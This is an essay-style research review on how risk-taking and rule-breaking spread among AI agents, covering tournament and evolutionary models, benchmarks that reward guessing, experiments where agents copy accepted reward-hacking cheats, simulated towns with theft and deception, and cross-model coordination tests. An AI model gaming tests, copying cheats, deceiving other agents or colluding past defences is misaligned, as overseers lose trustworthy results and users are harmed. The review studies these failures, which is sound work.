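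In large groups, selection favours whichever behaviour is most likely to produce the very highest payoffs. Dekel and Scotchmer call this tail dominance. How badly an agent loses makes no difference, because only the winner is copied.

The result is weaker when the whole population competes in a single contest. Suppose two behaviours each earn 2 half the time, and the rest of the time one earns 1 and the other earns 0. In a large population, someone almost always earns 2, so the better behaviour has almost no advantage, and the population alternates between the two. Risk-taking reliably prevails only if it can produce a payoff that the alternative never reaches. The gambler's payoff of 5 meets this condition. In a population of 100, a lone gambler has a 10 percent chance of taking over in a single round, while a lone safe agent among 99 gamblers has a chance of about 0.003 percent.

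### Agents that want to rank highly

Dekel and Scotchmer's agents inherit their gambles rather than choosing them. A cautious agent can also choose to gamble because it cares about its rank. Robson (1992), in *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Private and Social Attitudes to Risk*, assumed that people value their place in the wealth ranking as well as their wealth. They dislike risk when only wealth is at stake, but they take a fair bet if each dollar won would raise their rank sufficiently more than each dollar lost would lower it.

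Suppose an agent has equal chances of winning and losing a bet. Winning would move it past 30 rivals, while losing the same amount would let 10 rivals overtake it. On average, the agent gains 10 places, and its rivals lose 10 places between them without compensation. This happens when many rivals are slightly ahead of the agent and few are slightly behind. Robson's 1990 working paper shows that banning such bets generally raises total welfare if the starting distribution is efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing.

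Robson's model also implies that a nearly equal distribution always gives somebody a reason to gamble. Evidence on people doesn't support a simple link between equality and risk-taking, since people take more risks in more unequal countries. But a developer whose AI system ranks just below a cluster of close rivals could face the incentive Robson describes, even if the developer doesn't otherwise like taking risks.

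In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hvide (2002) studied a contest in which agents influence both the average and the variability of their output. In the only equilibrium, they take excessive risks and make little effort. One reason is that luck weakens the link between effort and winning. If two rivals make equal efforts and their outputs vary normally with standard deviation σ, a small extra effort e by one raises its chance of winning by about 0.28e/σ. Doubling σ halves this gain, so both can work less and still win half the time. Hvide found that giving the top prize to the most moderate output can sustain low risk and high effort.

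*Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2023) reaches a more favourable conclusion about winner-take-all prizes. When contestants choose both their effort and the distribution of their luck, giving the whole prize budget to the top performer maximises expected effort. This doesn't imply that the contestants take little risk.

### Gamblers that fail together

Biologists call a strategy bet-hedging when it accepts a lower average in return for less variation between generations. In *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019) simulated populations of up to 5,000 animals that chose between a safe payoff of 1.8 and a gamble that paid 0.2 or 3.8 with equal probability. The gamble pays 2 on average, so an animal that cared only about average payoff would take it.

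Gambling spreads if each gambler's luck is independent. Even when each animal gambled only once before reproducing, the half that did well had enough offspring to make up for the half that had hardly any. If all gamblers win or lose together, one bad season nearly wipes them out, and their long-run growth depends on how many gambles each makes before reproducing, as the table shows.

| Gambles before reproducing | Long-run value per gamble when all share the same luck | Safe payoff |
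|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 1.91 | 1.80 |

With ten gambles in a lifetime, good and bad results mostly cancel out. In this case, the simulated populations gambled almost all the time, even when their luck was fully shared.

AI agents that run on the same model may be like animals whose gambles succeed or fail together. If users switch after every result, a bad bet by a popular model could drive most of its users away at once. Users who wait for many results come closer to comparing averages, which would help a gamble like the one Haaland and colleagues describe, but not the gambler that averages 0.5.

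In a finite population, survival depends on more than the geometric mean. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* shows that it also depends on how much growth varies and on details of the model. *Navigating Uncertainty* (2024) finds that a newcomer with a lower average payoff and more variation is sometimes more likely to take over than one with a higher average and less variation. When the two possible payoffs are equally likely, only a higher average helps. When one is three times as likely as the other, variation can help or hurt, depending on which payoff is more likely.

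Selection can also favour a gamble that loses on average if copies inherit its result. Suppose each gambler tries an untested set of instructions that works 10 percent of the time, and copies of a successful agent keep those instructions. Of 500 gamblers, 50 succeed and leave five copies each, making 250. The copies do not have to repeat the gamble, so all 250 succeed and leave 1,250. Over the same two generations, 500 safe agents only replace themselves. *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving* (2020) finds that when reproductive success is heritable in this way, selection produces agents that avoid most risks but like gambles with a small chance of a very large gain.

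### Losses that fall on everyone

So far, only the agents that took a gamble have lost anything when it failed. Now suppose one gambler and nine safe agents work together and share the gambler's losses equally. If the gamble fails, each of the ten loses 0.1, instead of the gambler losing 1. If it succeeds, the gambler keeps the whole 5.

| | Gambler's average | Average of each safe agent | Group total |
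|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler bears its own losses | 0.5 | 1 | 9.5 |
| All ten share the losses | 1.31 | 0.91 | 9.5 |

The gamble lowers the group's total payoff by 0.5 whether or not losses are shared, but sharing them puts the gambler ahead. Users who compare average payoffs now copy the gambler, which stays 0.4 ahead of the safe agents however many others gamble. Once all ten agents gamble, each averages 0.5. This can happen without a winner-take-all prize or users who like risk.

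A larger shared loss doesn't restore the correction within the group. Even if a failure leaves all ten with nothing, the gambler averages 0.5 and each of its neighbours averages 0.1. As with spite, the gambler looks best only to users who can't see unaffected groups. When the danger reaches everyone, as in a race where the most reckless competitor sets the risk of disaster for all, users have no unaffected group to compare with.

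Rare disasters make the problem worse. Suppose a gamble earns the gambler an extra 0.1 per round but carries a 1 percent chance per round that everyone loses 100. Every agent then loses an average of 1 per round, ten times what the gambler gains. After 50 rounds, there is a 61 percent chance that no disaster has happened. The gambler is 5 ahead of the other agents either way, because everyone loses the same amount in a disaster. To correct this, users or a regulator would have to trace the loss to its cause and charge the agent responsible.

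### Do rankings of AI agents reward gambling?

The best-documented case is benchmark scoring that rewards guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. On such a test, a guess with a 20 percent chance of being right earns an average of 0.2 points, while "I don't know" earns 0. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes the same incentive in four benchmarks and argues that their scores influence which models developers release.

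Guessing also raises the average score on these benchmarks, so they don't reward variance for its own sake. They are closer to the shared-loss case, since a wrong answer harms the user but the score doesn't count that harm. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a rule that deducts 4 points for each wrong answer. Under this rule, a guess with a 20 percent chance of being right averages −3 points, and answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 80 percent likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to the main benchmarks and stating them in the instructions.

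Leaderboards can reward variation more directly when a developer publishes only its best result. On Chatbot Arena, users vote between answers from two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could test many versions there privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would be about two standard deviations above the average.

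A developer could therefore gain by making its versions more varied, even if this lowered their average quality somewhat. But each version's score combines many votes, so an agent that does very well in one conversation and very badly in the next has no particular advantage. Singh and colleagues' evidence is about selection among versions of a model, which is different from selection for agents that gamble.

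Trading contests come closer to the winner-take-all models. In October 2025, the research firm Nof1 gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. The goal was to maximize profit, and the AI models could borrow. After 17 days, Qwen was up 22.3 percent and GPT-5 had lost more than 62 percent, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*.

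A single contest of this length can't separate skill from luck. If six traders had no skill and their returns varied around zero with a standard deviation of 20 percent, the best of them would gain about 25 percent on average. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* acknowledges that early successes may be luck and warns against using one run to declare a permanent best model.

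A longer contest gave no sign that risk-taking helped. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports on ten models that traded currencies and other assets for six weeks, starting with $100,000 each. DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview borrowed relatively heavily and had larger falls in value during the contest, and DeepSeek finished last, down 15.1 percent. Kimi K2.5 managed risk more carefully and finished in the top three. GPT-5.4 took little risk and roughly broke even. This was also a single run, and heavy risk-takers should often finish last even when a contest favours them by rewarding only first place.

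There is little evidence that users choose high-variance agents. Neither contest measured whether people moved their money to the winner, and benchmark scores don't show which agents users adopt. A better test would be to run the same contest many times, show one group of users only the winner and another group the full records, and compare which agents each group picks.

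## How reckless conduct spreads by example

In the population studies, a reckless strategy spreads when users replace their assistants with ones that earn more. An agent can also become reckless while it is running because it has seen what other agents did, so the behaviour can spread without anyone switching models.

An agent may copy a behaviour because it was rewarded, or just because others are doing it. Removing the reward should stop the spread in the first case, but in the second the behaviour can keep spreading after it is no longer rewarded.

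A reckless example and its success are often hard to separate. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a swarm of agents that had to prove mathematical statements. One agent found that it could make an unproven conjecture trivially true by redefining a theorem's symbols. The platform automatically stored every accepted proof in a shared library, so agents that browsed the library for good technique found fraudulent proofs that had already been accepted.

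### A test that honest code can't pass

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) varied the example and its apparent success separately. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In 17 preregistered experiments, agents received programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed this test or by reporting the fault. It could also cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer, which its instructions forbade.

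The experiments covered six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. About 80 percent of them ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

Working alone, 7 percent of Luna agents cheated. Vaid then formed teams that shared a file of each member's previous code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

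Vaid didn't assign these agents to the two groups at random. A team that had already produced a cheat was probably working on a problem where cheating was easier or more tempting. A later experiment avoids this difficulty, because Vaid chose how many accepted cheats to put in the file.

| Accepted cheats in the file | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% cheated | 9% | 17% |
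| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

One example was enough to change most agents' behaviour. Luna's high starting rate probably comes from a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Describing the grading this way can lead agents to cheat without an example to follow. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty team file and did not see the sentence.

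Whether the example came from another agent also made little difference. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated, compared with all 84 when the same cheat came from a teammate. Most of the effect seems to come from seeing a method that works and a sign that the system allows it.

### What rejecting the cheat changed

Vaid also kept the code the same and changed only its label. Agents copied an accepted cheat 96 percent of the time. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, agents still copied it 68 percent of the time.

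In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat, 59 (34 percent) also cheated. Rejection made copying much less common, but the rate was still well above the 7 percent for agents working alone.

These agents may have copied the cheat because they expected a better result than their teammate got, not because they were conforming to the group. A rejected cheat still shows how to pass the faulty test, and an agent can run the visible tests and see the code pass. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared file stops the spread, since this would remove the method as well as the approval.

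Warnings worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. When the cheat had no label, a chat message from an honest agent naming the faulty test and the rule cut the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 of 84. In a separate comparison of agents given the same warning, 20 percent cheated when the cheat was unlabelled and 82 percent when it had been accepted.

A second warning reduced cheating further. With one cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 when one teammate objected, and 2 when two objected. *Mind Viruses* (2026), which studies ideas that agents pass on by openly persuading one another, likewise finds that these ideas fail to spread among agents explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas.

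### From neighbour to neighbour

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On one problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds when the 64 honest agents stayed silent, but ended at only 12 percent when they posted warnings.

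Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Imitation may not explain the whole gap, since neighbours who see the same failures could start cheating without copying each other. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none did when given an empty file.

Whether agents cheated also depended heavily on the problem. The published counts imply that four of the 12 networks worked on a second problem, where none of the 3,055 agents cheated despite the planted cheater.

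A similar difficulty arises outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a swarm in which agents shared exploits on a message board. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have attracted agents that were already cheating as well as led others to start.

The effect of an example can last beyond the task. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 percent of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new team file was empty, compared with 32 percent of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39 and 32 percent. Starting a new conversation may remove most of the effect.

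### Which models copy, and when copying lasts

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) tested other models and found almost the opposite ranking of developers.

Researchers trained small open-weight models to solve coding problems under a flawed grading system, and the models learned to cheat. The researchers then gave other models some of the small models' accepted code as a reference for solving different problems. With ten such references from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 85 percent of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77 percent, Claude Opus 5 17 percent, and GPT-5.5 less than 1 percent.

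A weak model can therefore lead a much stronger one to cheat. Most of the open-weight models in the study rarely copied, but some may have been willing to cheat but lacked the skill. Copying also depended on the form of the cheat. Opus 4.7 copied the Qwen model's cheat, which looked like ordinary test configuration, far more often than a cheat that abruptly ended the test program.

Hu and colleagues also passed code along chains of agents after the original cheater had left. Across all the problems, honest solutions gradually diluted the cheats. But on hard problems the cheats often persisted, and in some Gemini chains they became more common as agents added more persuasive justifications to the code.

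A simplified version of their analysis explains the difference. Suppose each agent sees k accepted solutions, of which a small share x are cheats. It sees a cheat with a probability of about kx, and copies it with probability θ. If it sees none, it solves the problem honestly with probability u. Among the next accepted solutions, the share of cheats is then about

x × kθ/u.

Cheating grows if kθ is greater than u, where k is the number of references, θ is the chance of copying and u is the success rate of honest attempts. With five references and a 10 percent chance of copying, the share of cheats doubles at each step if honest attempts succeed 25 percent of the time, and shrinks by more than a third if they succeed 80 percent of the time. The chance of copying is the same in both cases, but cheating spreads only when honest attempts often fail.

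### A town with agents from four developers

The published figures from a longer experiment differ from the news coverage, which suggested that well-behaved models behave worse in mixed groups. Verdict reported that agents that had followed rules with copies of the same model began breaking them around other models. Euronews (2026) noted that Claude agents contributed to crime in the mixed group despite being peaceful in their own.

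In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built five simulated towns, each with ten agents, and ran them for up to 15 days. The agents could use more than 120 tools, hold votes, trade credits, and attack or steal from one another. Each agent had a role, such as scientist or conflict mediator, and rules prohibited violence, theft, arson and deception. Four of the towns each ran on a different model. The fifth had the same roles and starting conditions but mixed all four models.

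The table shows the percentage of actions that were attacks, thefts or arson.

| Model | Agents alive at the end, own town | Violations, own town | Agents in mixed town | Violations, mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 3 | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 3 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 2 | 0.04% |

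Claude's increase comes from three violations in 8,168 actions. One agent, whose assigned role was to take the risks that others avoid, committed all three. The largest change was a decrease among Grok agents, which committed 10 violations in the mixed town. At their rate in the all-Grok town, they would have committed about 105.

The researchers also found no sign that Claude agents lied more in the mixed town. In the all-Claude town, they confirmed 18 cases of deception, nearly all by agents that begged for credits while hiding the ones they had. They confirmed 12 cases in the mixed town, none by a Claude agent.

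Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the overall patterns were consistent, but their figures come from one run per town. The claim that models behave worse when mixed with different models therefore rests on one published run of one mixture. In that run, two models broke the rules less often and two broke them very slightly more often.

That run also can't show whether agents copied each other. Grok agents may have been less violent because fewer neighbours attacked them, or because the three roles they held in the mixed town were less prone to conflict than the full set of ten.

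### Agents that never give in

Vaid's planted cheater ignored its neighbours' honesty. Physicists who study how opinions spread have a simple model of such agents. It builds on the voter model, in which each voter repeatedly picks a random neighbour and adopts that neighbour's opinion. In *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?* (2003), Mobilia added one "zealot" that favours an opinion.

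This zealot copied its neighbours like everyone else, but could also return to its favoured opinion on its own. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, notes that "zealot" originally meant a biased agent like this one, not an immovable one.

On an endless line or flat grid, Mobilia's zealot eventually wins over every voter, though extremely slowly on the grid. In three dimensions, its influence fades with distance. This is because a voter's opinion, traced back through the chain of neighbours it was copied from, follows a random path. That path is certain to reach the zealot eventually on a line or flat grid, but may never reach it in three dimensions.

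In *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007) studied zealots, voters who never change their opinion. If any voter can meet any other, each opinion's average share among ordinary voters settles at its share among the zealots, however many ordinary voters there are. One reckless zealot therefore converts everyone if no other zealot opposes it, but against three careful zealots it wins an average of 25 percent of ordinary voters.

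The process can take a long time. With one zealot among 1,000 voters, each voter updates about 700 times before the expected opposition halves.

If agents copy their neighbours at random, one permanent cheater and 64 permanently honest agents should produce about 1.5 percent cheating in a well-mixed population. In Vaid's networks, the rate reached 30 percent on one problem and stayed at zero on the other, so the agents were clearly not copying at random. On the first problem they gave a working cheat much more weight than an honest failure, and on the second they gave it no weight.

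### How large must a committed minority be?

A committed minority is a group that keeps to one behaviour whatever the others do. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested how many committed agents it takes to overturn a convention. Agents met in pairs and each chose a name, gaining 100 points if the names matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last few meetings. Once everyone used the same name, the researchers added agents that always used a different one.

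Here copying does help an agent, because a match earns points. Yet a minority can spread a new name even while most agents still use the old one. Suppose each agent uses whichever name most of its last five partners used. If 10 percent of a large population is committed to the new name, few agents meet three committed partners out of five, and only about 1 percent of the others adopt it. Above roughly 17 percent, enough agents switch to cause more to switch, until the whole population uses the new name.

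In experiments with people, about 25 percent of a group had to be committed to a new convention before the rest adopted it. Among language models, the share needed ranged from 2 to 67 percent. The lowest figure comes from a population of 48 copies of Llama 3 70B, where a single committed agent was enough to replace a name that this model's populations tended to abandon anyway. Replacing the name they favoured took more committed agents.

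A model's preferences in a group can also differ from its preferences alone. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) simulated the naming game with response probabilities from four models. For one pair of words, Llama 3.1 preferred one when alone, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other.

Luck also mattered less in larger groups. For another pair of words, GPT-4o populations that reached agreement chose the same word 60 percent of the time with three agents, 72 percent with ten, 98 percent with 100 and practically always with 1,000. A test with a few copies could therefore miss a convention that a large deployment would almost certainly adopt. Flint and colleagues used only single-model populations and no committed agents, so they don't show whether a minority has more or less influence as a group grows.

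### When the majority pulls the deviant in

Some deviant agents change their own behavior rather than the group's. Grok became less violent in the mixed town, and the habitual defector in the elected-manager study began to contribute when it joined four Claude agents. Unlike a planted cheater, both could respond to the other agents.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured this response with no reward for agreement. They showed an agent the opinions of all the others and asked which of two positions, A or B, it supported. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance of choosing A closely followed

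½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

Here m is A's share of support minus B's, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own leaning towards A. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The table gives two examples with β = 2.

| | Weak leaning (h = 0.1) | Strong leaning (h = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses A when the others are evenly split | 60% | 83% |
| Chooses A when 90% of the others support B | 6% | 17% |
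| Result if the population starts with 90% for B | B keeps its majority | A wins |

With the weak leaning, support for A falls from 10 percent towards 6 percent and stays low. With the strong leaning, it rises towards 17 percent and keeps rising. In either population, a lone supporter of B that follows this formula would have about a 99 percent chance of returning to A at its next turn.

A lone cheater has more influence than a lone dissenter because any agent that reads its working cheat can learn how to pass a test that honest code fails. The cheat works equally well however few agents use it. A dissenter offers only an opinion, so its influence depends on how many other agents share that opinion, how firmly they hold it and whether the model is already inclined toward it.

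When enough stubborn agents change a group's opinion, removing them may not change it back. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B that were choosing between two positions on gender classification. The majority switched and did not switch back after the stubborn agents left. No agent remembered earlier rounds, but the change lasted because each new answer followed the current majority. On a choice between renewable and non-renewable energy, where the model's leaning was stronger, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

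## How to test models against partners from other labs

A test that uses only copies of one model would have missed many of the failures described so far, such as those in the shared-fund game when one Qwen agent joined five Gemini agents. Cross-play can reveal such failures because it combines independently developed models that have had no chance to adapt to one another.

Let J(A, B) be the average payoff when model A takes the first role in a two-player game and model B takes the second. If the players share one payoff, A's self-play score is J(A, A), and the cross-play score of A and B is

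½ × [J(A, B) + J(B, A)].

The formula averages over both role assignments because a model may lead well but follow badly. If A and B each score 10 in self-play but only 2 together, both can play the game, and the 8-point drop comes from a mismatch between them. When players have separate payoffs, a single average can hide that one model gained by reducing the other's payoff, so each model needs a separate score.

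### From levers and card games to language models

Researchers first used cross-play on agents that learn by trial and error. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. They earn a reward only if they choose the same lever. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

Two agents that train together settle on one of the nine better levers and score 1. Agents from separate training runs have probably settled on different levers, so they match about one time in nine and average 0.11. They would do better if both chose the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out, but agents that train together never learn to choose it. Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of the game for each agent during training, so agents can't rely on arbitrary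 labels and learn to choose the 0.9 lever.

The gap also appears in more complex games. In three-player Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) found that other-play agents scored 23.98 with copies of themselves and 17.36 with agents from other training runs. Teams of three different agents did worse than teams of two copies and one outsider, so tests that mix only two kinds of agent may understate the problem. All these agents used the same training method, and *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) asks whether that makes the test too easy.

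Melting Pot, a set of test games, extended the method to groups whose members have partly conflicting interests. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) explains that agents may train in a game's environment but are tested with partners they have never met. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) distinguishes a resident mode, in which the agents under test are the majority, from a visitor mode, in which they are the minority. Replacing one member of a group with a risk-seeking agent tests the others in resident mode.

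*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2024 Concordia contest, which applied this design to language models. Twenty-five teams submitted agents for text-based scenarios such as haggling, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance. The best agents then played one another.

The agents averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). They did worse in scenarios that required them to discourage antisocial behaviour, which is the skill a group needs when one member is reckless. Several participants also reported much higher scores on the public practice scenarios than on the hidden ones. But every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and the teams wrote only the software around it, so the contest tested agents with unfamiliar partners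 but not with partners from other labs.

### Guessing what a light means

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, November 2026) tested current language models on nine small games. Zero-shot coordination means working with a new partner without practice or prior agreement.

In one of the games, Cat and Dog, a wall separates two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to name the animal. Alice can switch on a light on Bob's side for free, leave it off, pay 5 to remove the wall, or end the game. Bob can guess or decline to guess. The players share all rewards.

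| What happens | Shared payoff |
|---|---|
| Alice removes the wall and Bob names the animal | 5 |
| Alice uses the light and Bob reads it as intended | 10 |
| Alice uses the light and Bob reads it the other way | −10 |
| Alice uses the light and Bob declines to guess | 0.5 |
| Alice ends the game | 1 |

Nothing in the rules makes "on" mean cat rather than dog. If each player picks a meaning at random, they agree half the time and average 0. If each has a fixed meaning and the two differ, they lose 10 every time. Using the light is better on average than removing the wall only if Bob is more than 75 percent likely to read it as intended, the same confidence an agent needed in the stag hunt. Once Alice uses the light, Bob can no longer secure the 5 and must either gamble or accept 0.5.

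When paired, models from different labs scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning. It also wrote, "A guaranteed 5 is very safe. But a potential 10 is much better." It used "on" to mean cat, while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated dog as the natural meaning.

Hayler and colleagues offer other explanations for what looks like a taste for gambling. The models were reluctant to give up 5 to remove the wall, and they often treated an arbitrary meaning as the only natural one.

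Copies of one model didn't always agree either. GPT-5.2 originally removed the wall about 75 percent of the time. When the prompt added that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5 percent of the time. Otherwise it switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information. Self-play results can therefore depend on whether the prompt states that the partner is a copy.

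More capable models weren't reliably better. The small models Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think usually removed the wall, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking didn't. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed it more often with more reasoning. But GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

### Shared written principles

Hayler and colleagues then added a short set of principles to each agent's prompt, telling it to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention or division of roles. With these principles, models from different labs consistently removed the wall in Cat and Dog and earned 5.

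The next table shows how often two copies of a model failed badly in each of the nine games, with and without the principles. The researchers set a threshold for each game and counted any payoff at or below it as a failure. In Cat and Dog, the threshold was 0.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with principles | Grok 4.1 Fast | Grok 4.1 Fast with principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9% | 0% | 53% | 0% |
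| Ten rounds of a similar signalling game | 16% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| The same, with scrambled signals | 14% | 2% | 8% | 4% |
| Tiny Hanabi, one best convention | 10% | 18% | 23% | 5% |
| Tiny Hanabi, two equal conventions | 20% | 13% | 21% | 3% |
| Crossing a fragile bridge | 10% | 10% | 14% | 30% |
| Passing in a narrow tunnel | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Choosing a row and a column | 22% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
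| Matching levers over ten rounds | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The principles reduced failures in most games but also made agents too cautious. In one game, a bridge collapses if both agents stay on it too long, and agents given the principles each waited for the other to step on first. In the ten-round signalling game, GPT-5.2's average payoff fell from 83 to 50 out of 100, and Grok's fell from 96 to 50. The agents took the safe option in every round instead of using the early rounds to agree on what the signals meant.

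The researchers also had models write programs that played the games. Some programs paired cat and dog with the states of the light alphabetically, while others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and reached the opposite pairing. Alphabetical order also varies by language, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). With these programs, the principles closed the gap between self-play and cross-play in only two games.

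Hayler and colleagues assume that developers agree on the principles. In Cat and Dog, the result of partial agreement depends on which agent follows them. If only Alice does, she removes the wall, Bob sees the animal, and the pair still earns 5. When Bob is the only one following them, Alice may use the light, and Bob's cautious reply earns 0.5. A test of shared principles should therefore include a partner that ignores them and place that partner in every role.

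### A protocol for one risky partner

Games such as Cat and Dog test whether well-meaning agents understand one another. Testing how a reckless agent affects a group takes more steps. The following protocol combines methods from the experiments described so far and is not an established standard.

1. Fix the task, the number of seats and a welfare benchmark. In the shared-fund game, the best possible average payoff is the larger of 40(1 − p) and 20, where p is the probability of disaster. At a risk of 10 percent this is 36, so a group that always reaches the target looks perfect but keeps only 20 of a possible 36.
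2. Record self-play for the ordinary model and for the risky agent, using the same prompts and settings as in the later steps.
3. Replace one ordinary agent with the risky one. Rotate the seat it takes, and run a control in which the newcomer is an ordinary model from another lab, because any unfamiliar partner might disrupt the group.
4. Add risky agents one at a time until only one ordinary agent is left.
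5. Repeat these steps with different stakes and deadlines. In Payne's crisis games, GPT-5.2 looked restrained until it faced a deadline.
6. Report the worst partner, the loss to the others and the share of risky agents at which welfare collapses.

For the last step, let W(k) be the average payoff of the ordinary agents when k of the n seats hold risky agents. One risky partner lowers this average by W(0) − W(1), and the worst partner is the one that lowers it most. The collapse share is the smallest k/n at which the whole group's average payoff falls below a level chosen in advance, such as half the benchmark.

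At a disaster risk of 90 percent, each of the five Gemini agents lost an average of 10.8 units when grouped with one Qwen agent. The group's average also fell below half the benchmark, so the collapse share was one in six. Claude Haiku's groups usually succeeded even with two Qwen agents, so their collapse share was above one in three. When Willis and colleagues varied the composition of groups, welfare in some of their games held up until most of the strategies were selfish, which shows why step 4 matters.

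Some of the tests should also let the risky agents work together. Using *ORBIT*, a framework for testing groups of agents, Hagag (2026) found that two defences sharply reduced a single compromised agent's success but gave no measurable protection against colluding agents.

Testers who search for the worst partner will overestimate how much harm that partner does. Suppose twenty partners each make a group fail 20 percent of the time, and each plays ten games. There is a 92 percent chance that at least one of them will fail four or more times and appear at least twice as harmful as it is. Testers should therefore run the apparent worst partner again and report only the results of the new games.

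### Formal measures of robustness

Computer scientists have a stricter standard for groups with unpredictable members. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, call a set of strategies t-immune if no t agents can lower any other agent's payoff, whatever they do. In symbols, let σ be the agreed strategies and T any set of at most t agents. For every strategy τ that T might use, every agent i outside T must satisfy

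uᵢ(σ with T playing τ) ≥ uᵢ(σ).

A group of six agents that each contribute 20 units to the shared fund is not 1-immune, because if one contributes nothing, the fund reaches only 100 of the 120 target. For any five agents to reach the target without the sixth, each agent must contribute 24 units, which leaves it with 16 instead of 20. To protect against two agents that contribute nothing, each must contribute 30, which leaves it with 10.

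Immunity here also gives every member a reason to defect. If the other five contribute 24 units each, the group can survive one defector, so the sixth does best to contribute nothing and keep all 40 units. Abraham and colleagues' combined standard, (k, t)-robustness, addresses this by also requiring that no coalition of up to k agents can gain by deviating, whatever t other agents do.

Immunity covers every possible strategy, so a test can disprove it with one damaging partner but can't establish it by trying many harmless ones.

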